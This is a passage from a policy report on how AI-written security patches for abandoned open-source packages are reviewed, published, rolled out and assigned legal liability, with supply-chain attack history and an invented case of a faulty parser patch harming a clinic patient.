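| In between | 250 | 20 | One hour each | 250 | 10 | 6 |
| Narrow reach, small change, clean checks | 400 | 16 | Two hours each for a sample of 40 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 800 | 66 | | 930 | 31 | 20 |

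Spending two hours on every patch would take 1,600 hours. The sorted review takes 930 hours and misses 11 more bad patches overall, but 3 fewer in the group where they would do the most damage. Sorting also gets urgent fixes out sooner. One reviewer would need 40 weeks to work through all 800 patches in random order, so an important patch would wait 20 weeks on average. If the reviewer starts with the top group, those 150 patches take 15 weeks to review and wait between seven and eight weeks on average.

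The sample is good at catching mistakes the agent repeats. If the agent made the same error in 60 of the 400 low-risk patches, a random sample of 40 would almost certainly include at least one of them, and the reviewer could then search for the others. But a mistake in a single patch has only a 10% chance of being in the sample.

Sorting can also put dangerous patches in the wrong group. The change that made Debian's encryption keys guessable removed two lines, so it would have counted as small in a sort by line count. Reach is hard to measure too, because registry figures leave out vendored copies and private programs. Passing the checks means little if they can't detect the kind of mistake in the patch. A patch should therefore go to the top group whatever its size if it affects encryption, random numbers, passwords or permissions, deletes a feature, or changes behaviour on purpose. The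 agent that wrote the patch shouldn't choose its group.

### Can low-risk patches go without a reviewer?

Lbath and colleagues advise organisations to merge automatic dependency updates after tests, without mentioning human review. They cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of automated security updates and 3% broke the build. This is weak support for releasing an agent's patches without human review. A dependency update normally installs a version that the package's maintainers wrote and released, whereas nobody has vouched for an agent's patch to an abandoned package. The 3% also excludes updates that built correctly but then gave wrong results.

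Others want a person to approve every patch. Anthropic's patching tool requires this, according to TNW. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's policy council accept that AI-written code may improve, but say that a human still has to assess the added volume. Requiring approval doesn't create time for it, however. A reviewer with 100 hours for 800 patches has under eight minutes for each, far less than the ImageMagick maintainer needs to understand a report. An approval given that quickly provides little protection, and users may trust it more than a label saying that nobody had read the patch.

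Whether to wait for a review depends on how long it would delay the fix. In the earlier example of a company facing $10,000 a year in expected attack losses, a good patch avoids $8,000 a year, or about $154 a week. Suppose 4% of low-risk patches are bad, a review catches 70% of those, and each bad patch would cost the company $20,000. A review then saves an average of 0.04 × 0.7 × $20,000 = $560, which justifies waiting about three and a half weeks. If a bad patch would silently corrupt records and cost $200,000, the same calculation justifies waiting about 36 weeks. These estimates leave out the extra attacks that publishing a fix can cause, and counting them would justify a longer wait.

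Attackers may also be less interested in a package with few users. If an attack is a tenth as likely, the $560 review is worth waiting 36 weeks for. The patches that seem safest to release unread are therefore often the safest to delay, so low risk alone is a poor reason to skip the review.

A deadline is better than either blanket rule. Someone should carefully read every patch in the top group, and a second person should too if the package is very widely used. A low-risk patch should wait for a reviewer for a fixed period, perhaps a month, or less if attackers are already using the flaw. If nobody has read it by then, it is reasonable to release it as long as a failure would be obvious and easy to reverse. The release notes should say that no person has reviewed the patch, so that users with more to lose can check it themselves or wait.

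## Publishing a fix for someone else's project and rolling it out

A reviewed patch won't reach most users until it is in a published release, because package managers don't search pull requests, blog posts or forks. If a program accepts any version of a library from 2.4.1 up to 3.0.0, its developers will get a fix published as 2.4.2 the next time they update, but they will stay on 2.4.1 if the fix exists only in a stranger's repository. Chainguard, which sells maintained builds of open-source software, describes such a fix as existing only "in theory" in its essay *The Maintainer of Last Resort*.

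The person with the patch may also have a deadline. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that the Google team will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not anyone has patched it, and will shorten the wait to 30 days in 2028.

### Five ways to publish

| Route | Who has to agree | Who gets the fix through a normal update |
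|---|---|---|
| Owner's consent | The owner | Everyone whose program accepts the new version |
| Transfer by the registry | The registry's staff | Everyone whose program accepts the new version |
| Renamed fork | Nobody, if the licence allows changes | Only people who have switched to the fork |
| Distributor's patched package | The distributor | Users of that distribution |
| Maintainer of last resort | Depends on the name it publishes under | Depends on the name it publishes under |

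**The owner's consent** is worth seeking first, because an owner who has stopped working on a package may still answer email. Asking the owner to publish one release is safer than asking for permanent publishing rights, because the owner can read the change and no new person gains control of the package.

If the owner doesn't reply, a registry may **transfer the package**. PyPI has the most formal rules, called PEP 541. A project counts as abandoned only if PyPI's staff can't reach the owner, it has had no release for twelve months, and the owner has shown no activity on the site. Anyone who wants to take over must also show that they tried to contact the owner and have improved the code in their own fork, and explain why a fork under a new name wouldn't be enough. PyPI handled more than 500 requests in 2025 and cleared a backlog that had reached nine months.

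These rules work better for taking over a long-abandoned project than for fixing an urgent flaw. PyPI's staff may spend six weeks trying to reach the owner, which is longer than the 30 days that Project Zero will allow from 2028. Anyone who finds a flaw and may need this route should therefore apply as soon as the owner fails to answer the first report. The twelve-month rule also excludes a project whose only owner published a release within the past year and then disappeared.

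PyPI is stricter with people who want an abandoned name for something unrelated. While the rules were a draft, Rose (2017) worried in *RFC 2* that installers would suddenly pick up a different project under an old name. Langa (2017), who wrote the draft, replied that it allowed such reuse only if the existing package had no users, judging by its download figures.

After a transfer, the vulnerable versions remain on PyPI unless the new owner deletes them, according to the forum thread *The fate of artifacts after a PEP 541 transfer?*. Deleting them would break programs that request one of those exact versions. "Yanking" them is usually better, because ordinary installations then skip them but those programs can still install them.

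Other registries offer less. npm used to mediate for four weeks between an owner and a claimant, but suspended the process in February 2021 after a mistaken transfer. It now won't transfer a name just because another user wants it. If the owner of an abandoned npm package doesn't answer, an outsider can normally publish a fix only under a new name. The Rust registry, crates.io, dropped its mediation policy in 2024.

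**A renamed fork** can be ready within minutes, but every user has to switch to it. Developers who list the package directly can switch by changing one line. But most open-source components in a typical codebase are indirect dependencies, so the line to change is in somebody else's package. npm's `overrides` setting can substitute the fork throughout a program, but each developer still has to hear about the fork and decide whether to trust it.

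A Linux distribution can publish a patched package without the upstream maintainers' permission, as Debian did for cJSON. The distribution's users get the fix under the usual package name, but people who download the code from a registry or copy it into their own projects do not.

**A maintainer of last resort** also needs the owner's or the registry's help to publish under the project's old name. Without that help, it has to publish a renamed fork, though users may have more reason to trust it than other forks.

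### Akrites and EmeritOSS

On 25 June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a coalition whose founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), Akrites will run one confidential process for handling flaws in critical open-source software and send fixes to each project "on maintainers' terms". If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as maintainer of last resort, so that fixes to the latest version reach everyone. It has not explained how it will get publishing rights for these packages.

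Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each Akrites member must contribute one to ten engineers and pay a membership fee. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund, provides the initial money.

By 19 August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates, and had a first draft of its tools. It was arranging a security audit and expected to start taking automated reports in September. Its promise to repair abandoned packages was therefore still untested. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from Akrites' members, sets a good standard for judging that promise, which is how many patches users install rather than how many Akrites publishes.

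EmeritOSS, a smaller programme that Chainguard announced in December 2025, looks after selected mature projects whose maintainers have stepped away. According to BetaNews' *Chainguard aims to improve stewardship of mature open source projects*, the company can create a public fork, update vulnerable dependencies, publish new releases and state how much support users can expect. Anyone who depends on an unmaintained project can propose it. The projects Chainguard has taken on include kaniko, a tool for building software containers, which Google archived in 2025.

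Chainguard runs EmeritOSS and may add the projects to its catalogue of software images. That gives it a commercial reason to keep the work going, but also to prefer projects its customers use. Through EmeritOSS, Chainguard promises to carefully maintain a short list of projects, whereas Akrites has taken on the job of handling emergencies in any critical package.

Chainguard also plans its own maintainer of last resort, which it wants to hand to a neutral organisation if it works. It estimates that five engineers could publish one to two thousand fixes a year for $2 million to $4 million, or $1,000 to $4,000 per fix. This assumes that most reports arrive with a usable patch and need only a couple of hours of human judgement. If the engineers have to write most of the patches, they could publish only a few hundred a year. The company admits that both figures are guesses. Even a few hundred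 a year would cover the 110 published advisories without a fix that Nesbitt counted among heavily used packages, although agents will keep adding to that number.

Too many groups may soon be patching the same open-source projects. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) counts at least five projects and coalitions announced within two months, including Akrites, Athena (from Chainguard) and Lightwell (which IBM and Red Hat started for Red Hat's business customers). Chainguard warns that three companies could publish three patched versions of the same library and leave users to guess which one to trust. A public list of who is handling each package would prevent much of this confusion.

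### The dispute over Akrites

The phrase "maintainer of last resort" caused an argument on the oss-security mailing list. On 31 July 2026, Schwartz (2026) quoted a policy from pkgconf, a tool that helps programs find the libraries they need. Under the policy, forks are welcome if they use a different name, but the licence does not cover the pkgconf name, and nobody may present themselves as pkgconf's maintainer of last resort. Schwartz had also heard that Akrites would publish its own version of a project's software whenever the project failed to fix it "fast enough".

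David Wheeler, who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied on 3 August that this was wrong. He quoted the launch announcement, which limits the role to critical packages with no active maintainer.

Emily Shepherd answered that a project's licence and copyright don't change when its maintainer leaves. A licence may let others modify and redistribute the code without letting them use the project's name or present their fork as the original. She couldn't see how an organisation, however good its intentions, could declare itself the maintainer regardless of the licence.

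Aaron Rainbolt thought this distinction was too fine to matter. He pointed to cJSON, whose users would stay vulnerable if nobody stepped in. He argued that if a licence requires a new name, Akrites can rename its fork, as the Linux Foundation did with Valkey, a fork of the database Redis. An upstream project that dislikes the use of its name can ask for a change.

Wheeler is right about what Akrites has promised, but Schwartz's worry has some basis. Chainguard, a founding member of Akrites, wants its own service to step in even when maintainers are reachable but can't fix the flaw within a set time. "No active maintainer" also needs a definition. Many healthy projects leave reports unanswered, so a body that defines the term loosely could overrule a maintainer who is merely slow.

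Shepherd's objection is a good reason to rename the fork, but not to leave the flaw open, because open-source licences allow anyone to publish a modified version. Rainbolt's answer deals with the legal problem, but he treats renaming as easier than it is. Valkey had a large community and a public quarrel to attract attention, but few people will notice a new name for a small library four levels down in their dependencies. If the original maintainer is dead or unreachable, nobody will ask Akrites to stop using the old name, so Akrites shouldn't take silence as permission.

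Registries could settle most of this by letting someone other than the owner publish one reviewed security release under a package's existing name. The release would be clearly labeled with who made it, and users would get it through normal updates. The owner would keep the package and could withdraw the release on returning, and the publisher would not be presented as the project's new maintainer.

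### How attackers take over packages

Any procedure that lets a stranger repair a package can also let an attacker in. In 2018 the developer of event-stream, a popular npm package, gave it to someone who had emailed to offer help. The new owner added a dependency called flatmap-stream. A malicious release of that dependency then targeted Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet (Nesbitt, 2026, *Unfinished Work in Package Security*). Developers kept installing event-stream under the same name, with no sign that someone else now controlled it.

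The attack on XZ Utils, a compression library in most Linux systems, took more patience. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years. Other accounts, probably run by the same attacker, complained that the project was poorly maintained and pressed its exhausted maintainer to share control. Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases and in early 2024 published two containing a back door into machines that accept remote logins. The engineer Andres Freund found it after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower. By then the releases had reached only test versions of the main Linux distributions.

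Both attackers offered help that a tired maintainer needed, and honest rescuers do the same. Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 16% had lost all their core developers. Of those, 41% survived, and in 86% of the surviving projects the rescuer was a single new developer. Banning strangers from taking over would therefore end many more projects than it protected.

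Making adoption easy is also risky. In June 2026 an attacker adopted more than 400 orphaned packages, which had no owner left to ask. The packages were in the Arch User Repository, where Arch Linux users share build recipes, and the attacker changed them to install a program that stole passwords.

A maintainer of last resort could reduce the danger by giving tired maintainers a safe place to hand over their projects. Chainguard argues that the lack of such a place helped make the XZ attack possible. But a single body that can update thousands of dormant packages is a much more valuable target than any one of their owners. Chainguard calls a compromised maintainer of last resort a "skeleton key" and considers it worse than having none.

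Suppose 1,000 packages have separate owners, and each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control to an attacker. On average, attackers take over one package a year. If one body controls all 1,000 and faces the same 0.1% chance, the average is still one a year, but all the packages are lost at once. Attackers will also spend far more to get 1,000 packages than one, so the body has to be much more secure than a typical owner just to match the original risk.

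A body that publishes fixes for abandoned packages can limit the damage if something goes wrong by holding publishing rights to a package only while it is releasing a fix, and by requiring two people to approve each release. Bug reports are untrusted input, so an agent that reads them should not be able to publish. The body also needs a slow and careful process for returning a package to its owner, because an attacker could pose as a returning maintainer.

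### From signature to rollback

**Signed provenance** is a record of which source code and build system produced a release. Users can check it before installing. It would have helped with XZ Utils, where part of the malicious code was in the released archive but not in the public repository. It would not have exposed the rest, which an authorised maintainer had hidden in the repository's test files.

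Provenance also can't show that code is safe. In December 2024 attackers interfered with the build system of Ultralytics, a Python package, and their first malicious releases carried genuine provenance records because the project's own system had built them. Signing tools can fail too. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore, a widely used signing system, that could have let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed it on 22 November 2026, the day Chainguard reported it. A publisher should release the review record along with the signature, so that users can see who examined the change as well as where it was built.

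A small first group should get the release before everyone else. CrowdStrike, a security company, skipped this step on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and crashed about 8.5 million of them. The update's new rules for detecting attacks used 21 pieces of information, but the program provided only 20, so it read memory it shouldn't have. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st place.

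CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started and couldn't download the fix, so people had to repair them by hand. The company already released new versions of its software in stages, but it had sent detection rules to everyone at once because they were meant to stop new attacks quickly. That is also the usual argument for rushing a security patch.

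A short trial usually adds little risk in comparison. If the chance of an attack is 2% a month, waiting one day adds about 0.07 percentage points. Even at 50% a month, it adds only about 2.3 points.

The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The NSA case suggests that hurried patching can disrupt even a well-resourced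 organisation, but the whole series should not be counted as evidence against patching.

The first group to receive a patch has to be large enough to reveal a problem. Suppose a patch breaks a program for one user in 1,000. A group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. If only one affected user in 20 reports the problem, the group needs about 60,000 people for the same chance of a report. For a program with a million users, starting with a group of that size would still limit the breakage to about 60 people instead of 1,000.

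A registry can offer a pre-release version, which package managers install only for people who ask for it, but it can't send a release to a random 6% of users. Debian similarly holds packages in its unstable branch until they meet its requirements, with a shorter wait for urgent changes. People who volunteer to try a pre-release may not be typical users, so the publisher should invite some who run old systems or unusual processors.

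**Monitoring** is harder for a library than for a product like CrowdStrike's, which sends data back to its maker. The publisher of a package usually can't see whether it is working, but can rerun the tests of projects that depend on it, watch for users returning to the old version, and read their bug reports. Users may send those reports to the abandoned repository, so the release notes should give an address that somebody checks.

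A **stop rule** is a condition, set in advance, for halting the rollout. Suppose 3,000 machines normally produce a total of six crash reports a day. Stopping the rollout at 13 reports in a day would cause a false alarm on fewer than 1% of days. If the patch triples the crash rate, this rule has about a 91% chance of catching the problem on the first day. If the patch only doubles the rate, the chance is about 42%, so the trial should run for several days. One confirmed case of lost data or a machine that won't start should stop the rollout whatever the crash count.

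**Rollback** usually takes more than withdrawing the release, which prevents most new installations but doesn't change existing ones. The quickest way to reach existing users is to publish the old code again under a higher version number. This also brings back the flaw, and attackers can now use the withdrawn patch to find it. The publisher should therefore prepare a temporary workaround before the rollout starts, such as a setting that turns off the vulnerable feature. Devices need to keep a copy of the old firmware that they can start from if the new firmware fails.

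Users can add their own delay with a "cooldown" setting, now available in many package managers, that ignores releases younger than, say, seven days. Urgent security fixes need exceptions, and Nesbitt would like a shared, funded service to review them. He also describes how the setting can fail without warning. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a tool for building software, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after it was published. The project had set a seven-day cooldown, but its version of the package manager was too old to support the setting.

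### Why some copies stay vulnerable

Users get fixes sooner if they don't have to do anything. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence on 8.4 million vulnerable computers. Silent updates, which install without asking the user, reached half the machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41. The studies date from 2009 and 2015, so the figures may be different now. Lbath and colleagues also cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

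Silent updates deliver bad releases as efficiently as good ones. In December 2023, attackers published a malicious version of Ledger's Connect Kit, which links websites to cryptocurrency wallets. The websites loaded the latest version whenever they ran, so the attack reached users without any developer approving an update. The faster updates reach users, the more the publisher needs to release to one group first and have a rule for when to stop the rollout.

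Vendored copies get no updates of either kind. After a certificate failure in October 2026, browser makers used their central lists to block eight signing certificates, Nesbitt (2026) reports in *This Week in Package Management*. The company eMudhra, which issues certificates that vouch for the identity of websites, had created them in a way that let anyone recover their private keys. Tools that carried their own copy of the list of trusted issuers each needed a new release, as did dozens of package managers, language runtimes and certificate bundles. Those projects responded quickly because they have active maintainers, but an abandoned program has nobody to replace a forgotten copy inside it.

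Whoever publishes a fix can search public code for copies of the vulnerable code and tell their owners. The advisory should list every affected version and describe the vulnerable code well enough for scanners to detect copies under other names. The publisher can't see private copies, so their owners have to search for them.

Fixes can take even more steps to reach devices. A fix for a small library may have to be added to a development kit, then to a chip supplier's version of that kit, then to the manufacturer's firmware, and finally installed by the device's owner. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of happening, only about 41% of devices get the fix. Many devices also accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so even a capable owner can't apply the patch if the manufacturer has ended support.

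These devices often run old versions of the code. Akrites promises fixes only for the latest version of a package, and Chainguard plans to start with the same limit, so a manufacturer will usually have to arrange its own backport.

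## Who answers when a patch breaks something

If a faulty patch injures someone in the European Union, the company that sold the finished product will usually have to pay, even if it never saw the patch. Volunteers or non-profits that wrote and released the patch for free mostly won't. In the United States, more depends on who was careless and what their contracts say. A business that loses only money has a weaker claim in both places.

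An invented case helps to compare the rules. In 2028, clinics use a scheduling program that reads hospital referrals with an abandoned open-source parser. The parser crashes when any field in a record exceeds 255 characters. A security firm's agent writes a patch that skips such records without reporting an error. The proof-of-concept input no longer causes a crash, the parser's few tests pass, and an engineer at the firm approves the patch. A non-profit foundation publishes it. One clinic's administrator has switched on automatic updates, so the program installs the new parser overnight.

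Some doctors write long notes, and the clinic now loses about one valid referral in 400. One lost referral is for a patient whose cancer goes undiagnosed for an extra seven months. The clinic also loses $40,000 in missed appointments and staff time.

### What each party knew and controlled

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Original author | How long a valid field could be | Nothing since leaving the project |
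| Security firm | The crash and the PoC | The agent's instructions, the checks and the patch |
| Model developer | How often its model makes mistakes in general | The model |
| Foundation | The firm's test results | Whether and how to publish |
| Scheduling company | What real referrals look like | The choice of parser, its own tests and the update setting |
| Clinic's administrator | That a lost referral can be dangerous | Whether updates install automatically |

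Nobody who read the patch knew that long notes were normal. The scheduling company was best placed to find out, because it had real referrals and could have tested the new parser on them before clinics received it. Even counting the records before and after parsing would have revealed the problem. That is a good reason to make the company pay the patient first.

The administrator is the hardest to blame, because automatic updates usually make users safer. EU rules will require makers to turn them on by default for many products from December 2027.

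### What a licence disclaimer covers

Nearly every open-source licence disclaims responsibility for the software. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides software "as is", without a warranty, and rejects liability for any damage. This gives the parser's author good protection against claims by the scheduling company, which took the code for free on those terms.

The disclaimer doesn't bind the patient, who never accepted it. Many countries also restrict what a disclaimer can exclude. In Britain, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The parser's licence also doesn't cancel promises that someone else makes later. If the scheduling company's contract guarantees clinics a reliable service, the company is still bound by that guarantee.

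The MIT licence's disclaimer of liability may not protect whoever publishes an agent's patch. It covers "authors or copyright holders", and the publisher may be neither, because US law grants no copyright in code that a machine wrote without human authorship. The publisher should therefore add its own disclaimer. Version 3 of the GPL, another common licence, has a broader disclaimer that covers anyone who modifies or passes on the program under its terms.

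### Compensation in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain harm that defective products cause to people, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. Products sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

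Each member state has to put the directive into national law, and not all were ready. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany published its act on 27 October, while Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. People generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, so patients in a country that is late may have to sue under its older law.

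Software now explicitly counts as a product. The patient has to prove that the scheduling program was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that the patient suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Causation would be the hardest to prove, because doctors might disagree about what an earlier appointment would have changed. If proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

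The company would probably argue that its program worked when it was sold. That defence fails if the defect came from an update within the company's control, including someone else's update that the company authorised or consented to. According to the recitals, or explanatory notes, in the European Union's adopted *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to connect one.

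In the hypothetical case, the company built the setting that fetches new versions of the parser. That looks much more like consent than the clinic replacing the file by hand would. The company could also send updates itself, which is another form of control under the directive. The patient therefore has the stronger argument, although no court has yet interpreted these rules.

If the company is liable, it can't use its contract to avoid paying the patient, and it can't pay less because the firm or the clinic also made mistakes. It can try to recover money from others who are liable, but the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion protects the original author and normally the foundation, though either could still face a claim under national negligence law. The foundation would lose the exclusion if it sold the patched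 parser, and a company that sells maintained open-source packages can be liable for its patches for the same reason.

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product and then supplies it commercially also counts as its manufacturer. According to the recitals, this doesn't apply to ordinary repairs. A narrow security patch should normally qualify as a repair, but a rewrite that changes what the program does might not. Bad patches are harder to classify because creating a new hazard is one sign of a substantial modification, so a repairer who makes a mistake could count as the manufacturer.

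The model developer is less likely to be sued. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. But here the agent was used to write the parser and never became part of the scheduling program. The patient would have to show that a defect in the agent caused the injury, even though the firm, the foundation and the scheduling company could all have stopped the patch. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

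The clinic can't recover its $40,000 under the directive, which excludes purely financial losses and damage to data used for professional purposes. It has to rely on its contract with the scheduling company or on other national law.

### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

While the directive covers compensation after an injury, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets rules for how makers keep products secure. Because it is a regulation, it applies without national laws to implement it. Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the main requirements still take effect in December 2027. They exclude medical devices, which have their own rules, but ordinary appointment software usually isn't a medical device.

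Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a maker must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw or that a severe security incident has occurred. A full notification must follow within 72 hours. The lost referrals could count as a severe incident because the program failed to protect important data.

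Article 13, reproduced by springlex (2024), will also require makers to check that the third-party components they choose, including open-source code that nobody sells, don't compromise their product. They will have to deal with flaws in those components throughout the product's support period, normally at least five years, even if the components' developers have abandoned them.

A maker that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it writes. An abandoned parser has no maintainer to tell, and the Act doesn't require the maker to publish its fix. Fifty companies could each repair their own copy, comply with the Act and leave everyone else exposed. They would do more good by sending their fixes to a maintainer of last resort such as Akrites.

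The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* sets out their duty to have a documented security policy, but they don't face the Act's fines. A foundation that looks after the parser for years would probably qualify as a steward, but one that publishes a single fix and leaves might not. People who only contribute code to a project that isn't their responsibility fall outside the Act, so those most likely to leave soon after a repair have the fewest duties.

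### How US law differs

The United States has no equivalent national rule that makes software companies pay for harm even when they are not at fault, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The patient would probably sue the scheduling company for negligence and would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care. Letting an untested parser reach clinics would be strong evidence of that.

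The clinic's case would depend mainly on its contract. Software contracts often limit damages to what the customer paid over a period such as a year. In many states, the economic loss rule also prevents a business that has lost only money from avoiding such limits by suing for negligence. If the clinic pays $6,000 a year and the contract has a one-year limit, it would probably recover at most $6,000 of its $40,000 loss.

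Delta Air Lines is testing those limits in court. It sued CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024, claiming losses of more than $500 million. CrowdStrike says the contract limits its liability to less than $10 million and that the economic loss rule bars Delta's other claims. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding whether they are true.

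Part of Delta's case is that it had turned automatic updates off and received the update anyway. The clinic had turned them on, so it couldn't easily argue that the update was unauthorised. It might still claim gross negligence, but that claim is harder to make against a company that tested a patch badly than against one that didn't test it at all.

The patient might also sue the foundation. US law doesn't generally require anyone to rescue a stranger, but a person who starts to help can be liable for doing it carelessly. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, applies this even to unpaid help if it increases the risk of physical harm or if people rely on it. The foundation could have ignored the parser without legal risk, but it may have exposed itself to a claim by publishing a bad patch.

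### What a signature is worth

Many projects require a named person to take responsibility for AI-written code. Under the Linux kernel's rules, an agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch. A human has to review the code, add that line and accept full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line identifies the AI model and tools. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read everything an AI writes for them before asking for a review, and to be able to answer questions about it.

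The kernel's sign-off certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, not that the code works. Even that right can be difficult to certify if a model may have copied the code from somewhere, which is why QEMU, a program that imitates other computers, banned AI-generated contributions in 2025. The kernel uses a separate line, "Reviewed-by", for technical review, but this does not guarantee that the code works either.

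The engineer in the invented case could truthfully certify that the PoC no longer crashed the parser and that the tests passed, but not that valid records would survive, because nobody at the firm knew how long a valid field could be. A signature on the whole patch would not show which of these claims the engineer was able to certify.

A signer who can't judge the code also does little to reduce the share of bad patches. Suppose 10% of patches are bad, and the signer approves 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. About 9.5% of the approved patches will be bad. With a signer who approves the same share of good patches but only 30% of the bad ones, that falls to about 3.4%. Both signers add the same line of text, so users can't tell from the signature alone which kind of review a patch got.

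Naming a person responsible for each patch identifies someone who can answer questions, and that person may take more care. But it can also direct blame at an employee who had little control over the process. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human often takes the blame for an automated system's failure. If a firm gives its engineer ten minutes to review each patch, the firm should answer for the result.

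The sign-off rules also work better in Linux than they would in an abandoned project, because a Linux maintainer can question the signer and refuse the patch. When a project has no maintainer, the publisher should ask each signer to state what they checked and what remains unknown. LLVM's rule suggests testing whether the signer can answer questions about the patch. Here, "What happens to a valid record with a 300-character note?" would have been a sufficient test. A signer who can't answer should certify only the checks they ran.

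### Does the law discourage repairs?

Under the Product Liability Directive, companies that sell products in the EU can be liable for missing security updates as well as faulty ones, if providing them was within the maker's control. If the scheduling company had left the parser alone and an attacker had used the flaw to delete referrals, the patient could have made a similar claim, and the attacker's involvement wouldn't have reduced the company's liability.

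Outsiders have more reason to do nothing. In the earlier example of 100 companies using one package, publishing a good patch saved the companies a combined $222,000 a year, after subtracting $18,000 in expected breakage. If the publisher had to pay for the breakage, it would lose $18,000 and receive none of the savings. That loss is several times what Chainguard estimates it costs to publish a fix. A careful publisher might therefore withhold a patch that would help nearly everyone.

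It is unclear how often this happens. Disclaimers and the economic loss rule already block many claims, and lawsuits against volunteer developers are rare. But lawmakers have raised the concern. According to a document published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, asked for a clarification in the new German act that ordinary maintenance and repair don't normally make someone a manufacturer. The Bundesrat noted that injured consumers are likely to turn to the local business that did the work.

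**A safe harbour** would protect publishers from some claims, but complete protection would go too far. The weak patch in the earlier example has an expected breakage cost of $120,000 across 30 companies, which is $102,000 more than the good patch. A publisher that can never be sued has no financial reason to prevent that extra damage.

Protection should therefore depend on the publisher's conduct. The publisher would have to reproduce the flaw, compare the program's behaviour on valid data before and after the patch, say who reviewed the patch, release it in stages and keep records. A grossly negligent publisher would lose the protection. The security firm and the foundation wouldn't have qualified, because neither checked whether valid records survived. The list of checks could come from an existing scheme. *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (springlex, 2024)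 describes the Commission's power to create voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software.

The United States limited liability for an earlier mass software repair through the Y2K Act of 1999, which dealt with programs that couldn't handle dates after 1999. The law gave defendants notice and up to 90 days to fix a problem before they could be sued, but it didn't cover claims for injury or death. A safe harbour for abandoned software should keep that exception where the injured person has nobody else to claim from. In the EU, an injured patient can usually claim from the product's maker, so protecting a non-profit publisher is less likely to leave the patient uncompensated.

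Insurance can compensate victims, and it can encourage better checks because insurers can charge careful publishers less. But one bad patch can cause thousands of claims at once. If it breaks 2,000 products and each leads to a $20,000 claim, the total is $40 million. Insurers may limit or refuse cover for such losses, and since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm caused by generative AI. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at insurance brokers, warns that Germany's new law could leave gaps in businesses' existing policies. Brokers benefit from such warnings, but anyone selling patched software should still check their cover.

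**Funded stewards** provide someone to correct the bad patch, which neither a safe harbour nor insurance does. The Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026) calls for investment in maintainers and in checking patches as well as in finding flaws. The foundation would benefit from that money, but the argument is sound. Companies that earn money from a component should help fund its steward, because they know how people use it and would otherwise each have to repair it themselves.

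Under the fairest arrangement, the company that sells the product carries insurance and pays the injured person. The publisher is protected if it carries out the required checks, and a funded steward stays responsible for later corrections. A small company could still go bankrupt after a serious failure. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to.

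### Records that make a fault traceable

None of these rules works well if nobody can find out which change caused the harm. The records have to connect the patient's missing appointment to a line in the parser, across several organisations that may never have dealt with each other.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it would reveal in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw report and PoC | Security firm | That the firm tested only an attack, not a valid long note |
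| Source code before and after, with build settings | Security firm | The line that skips records |
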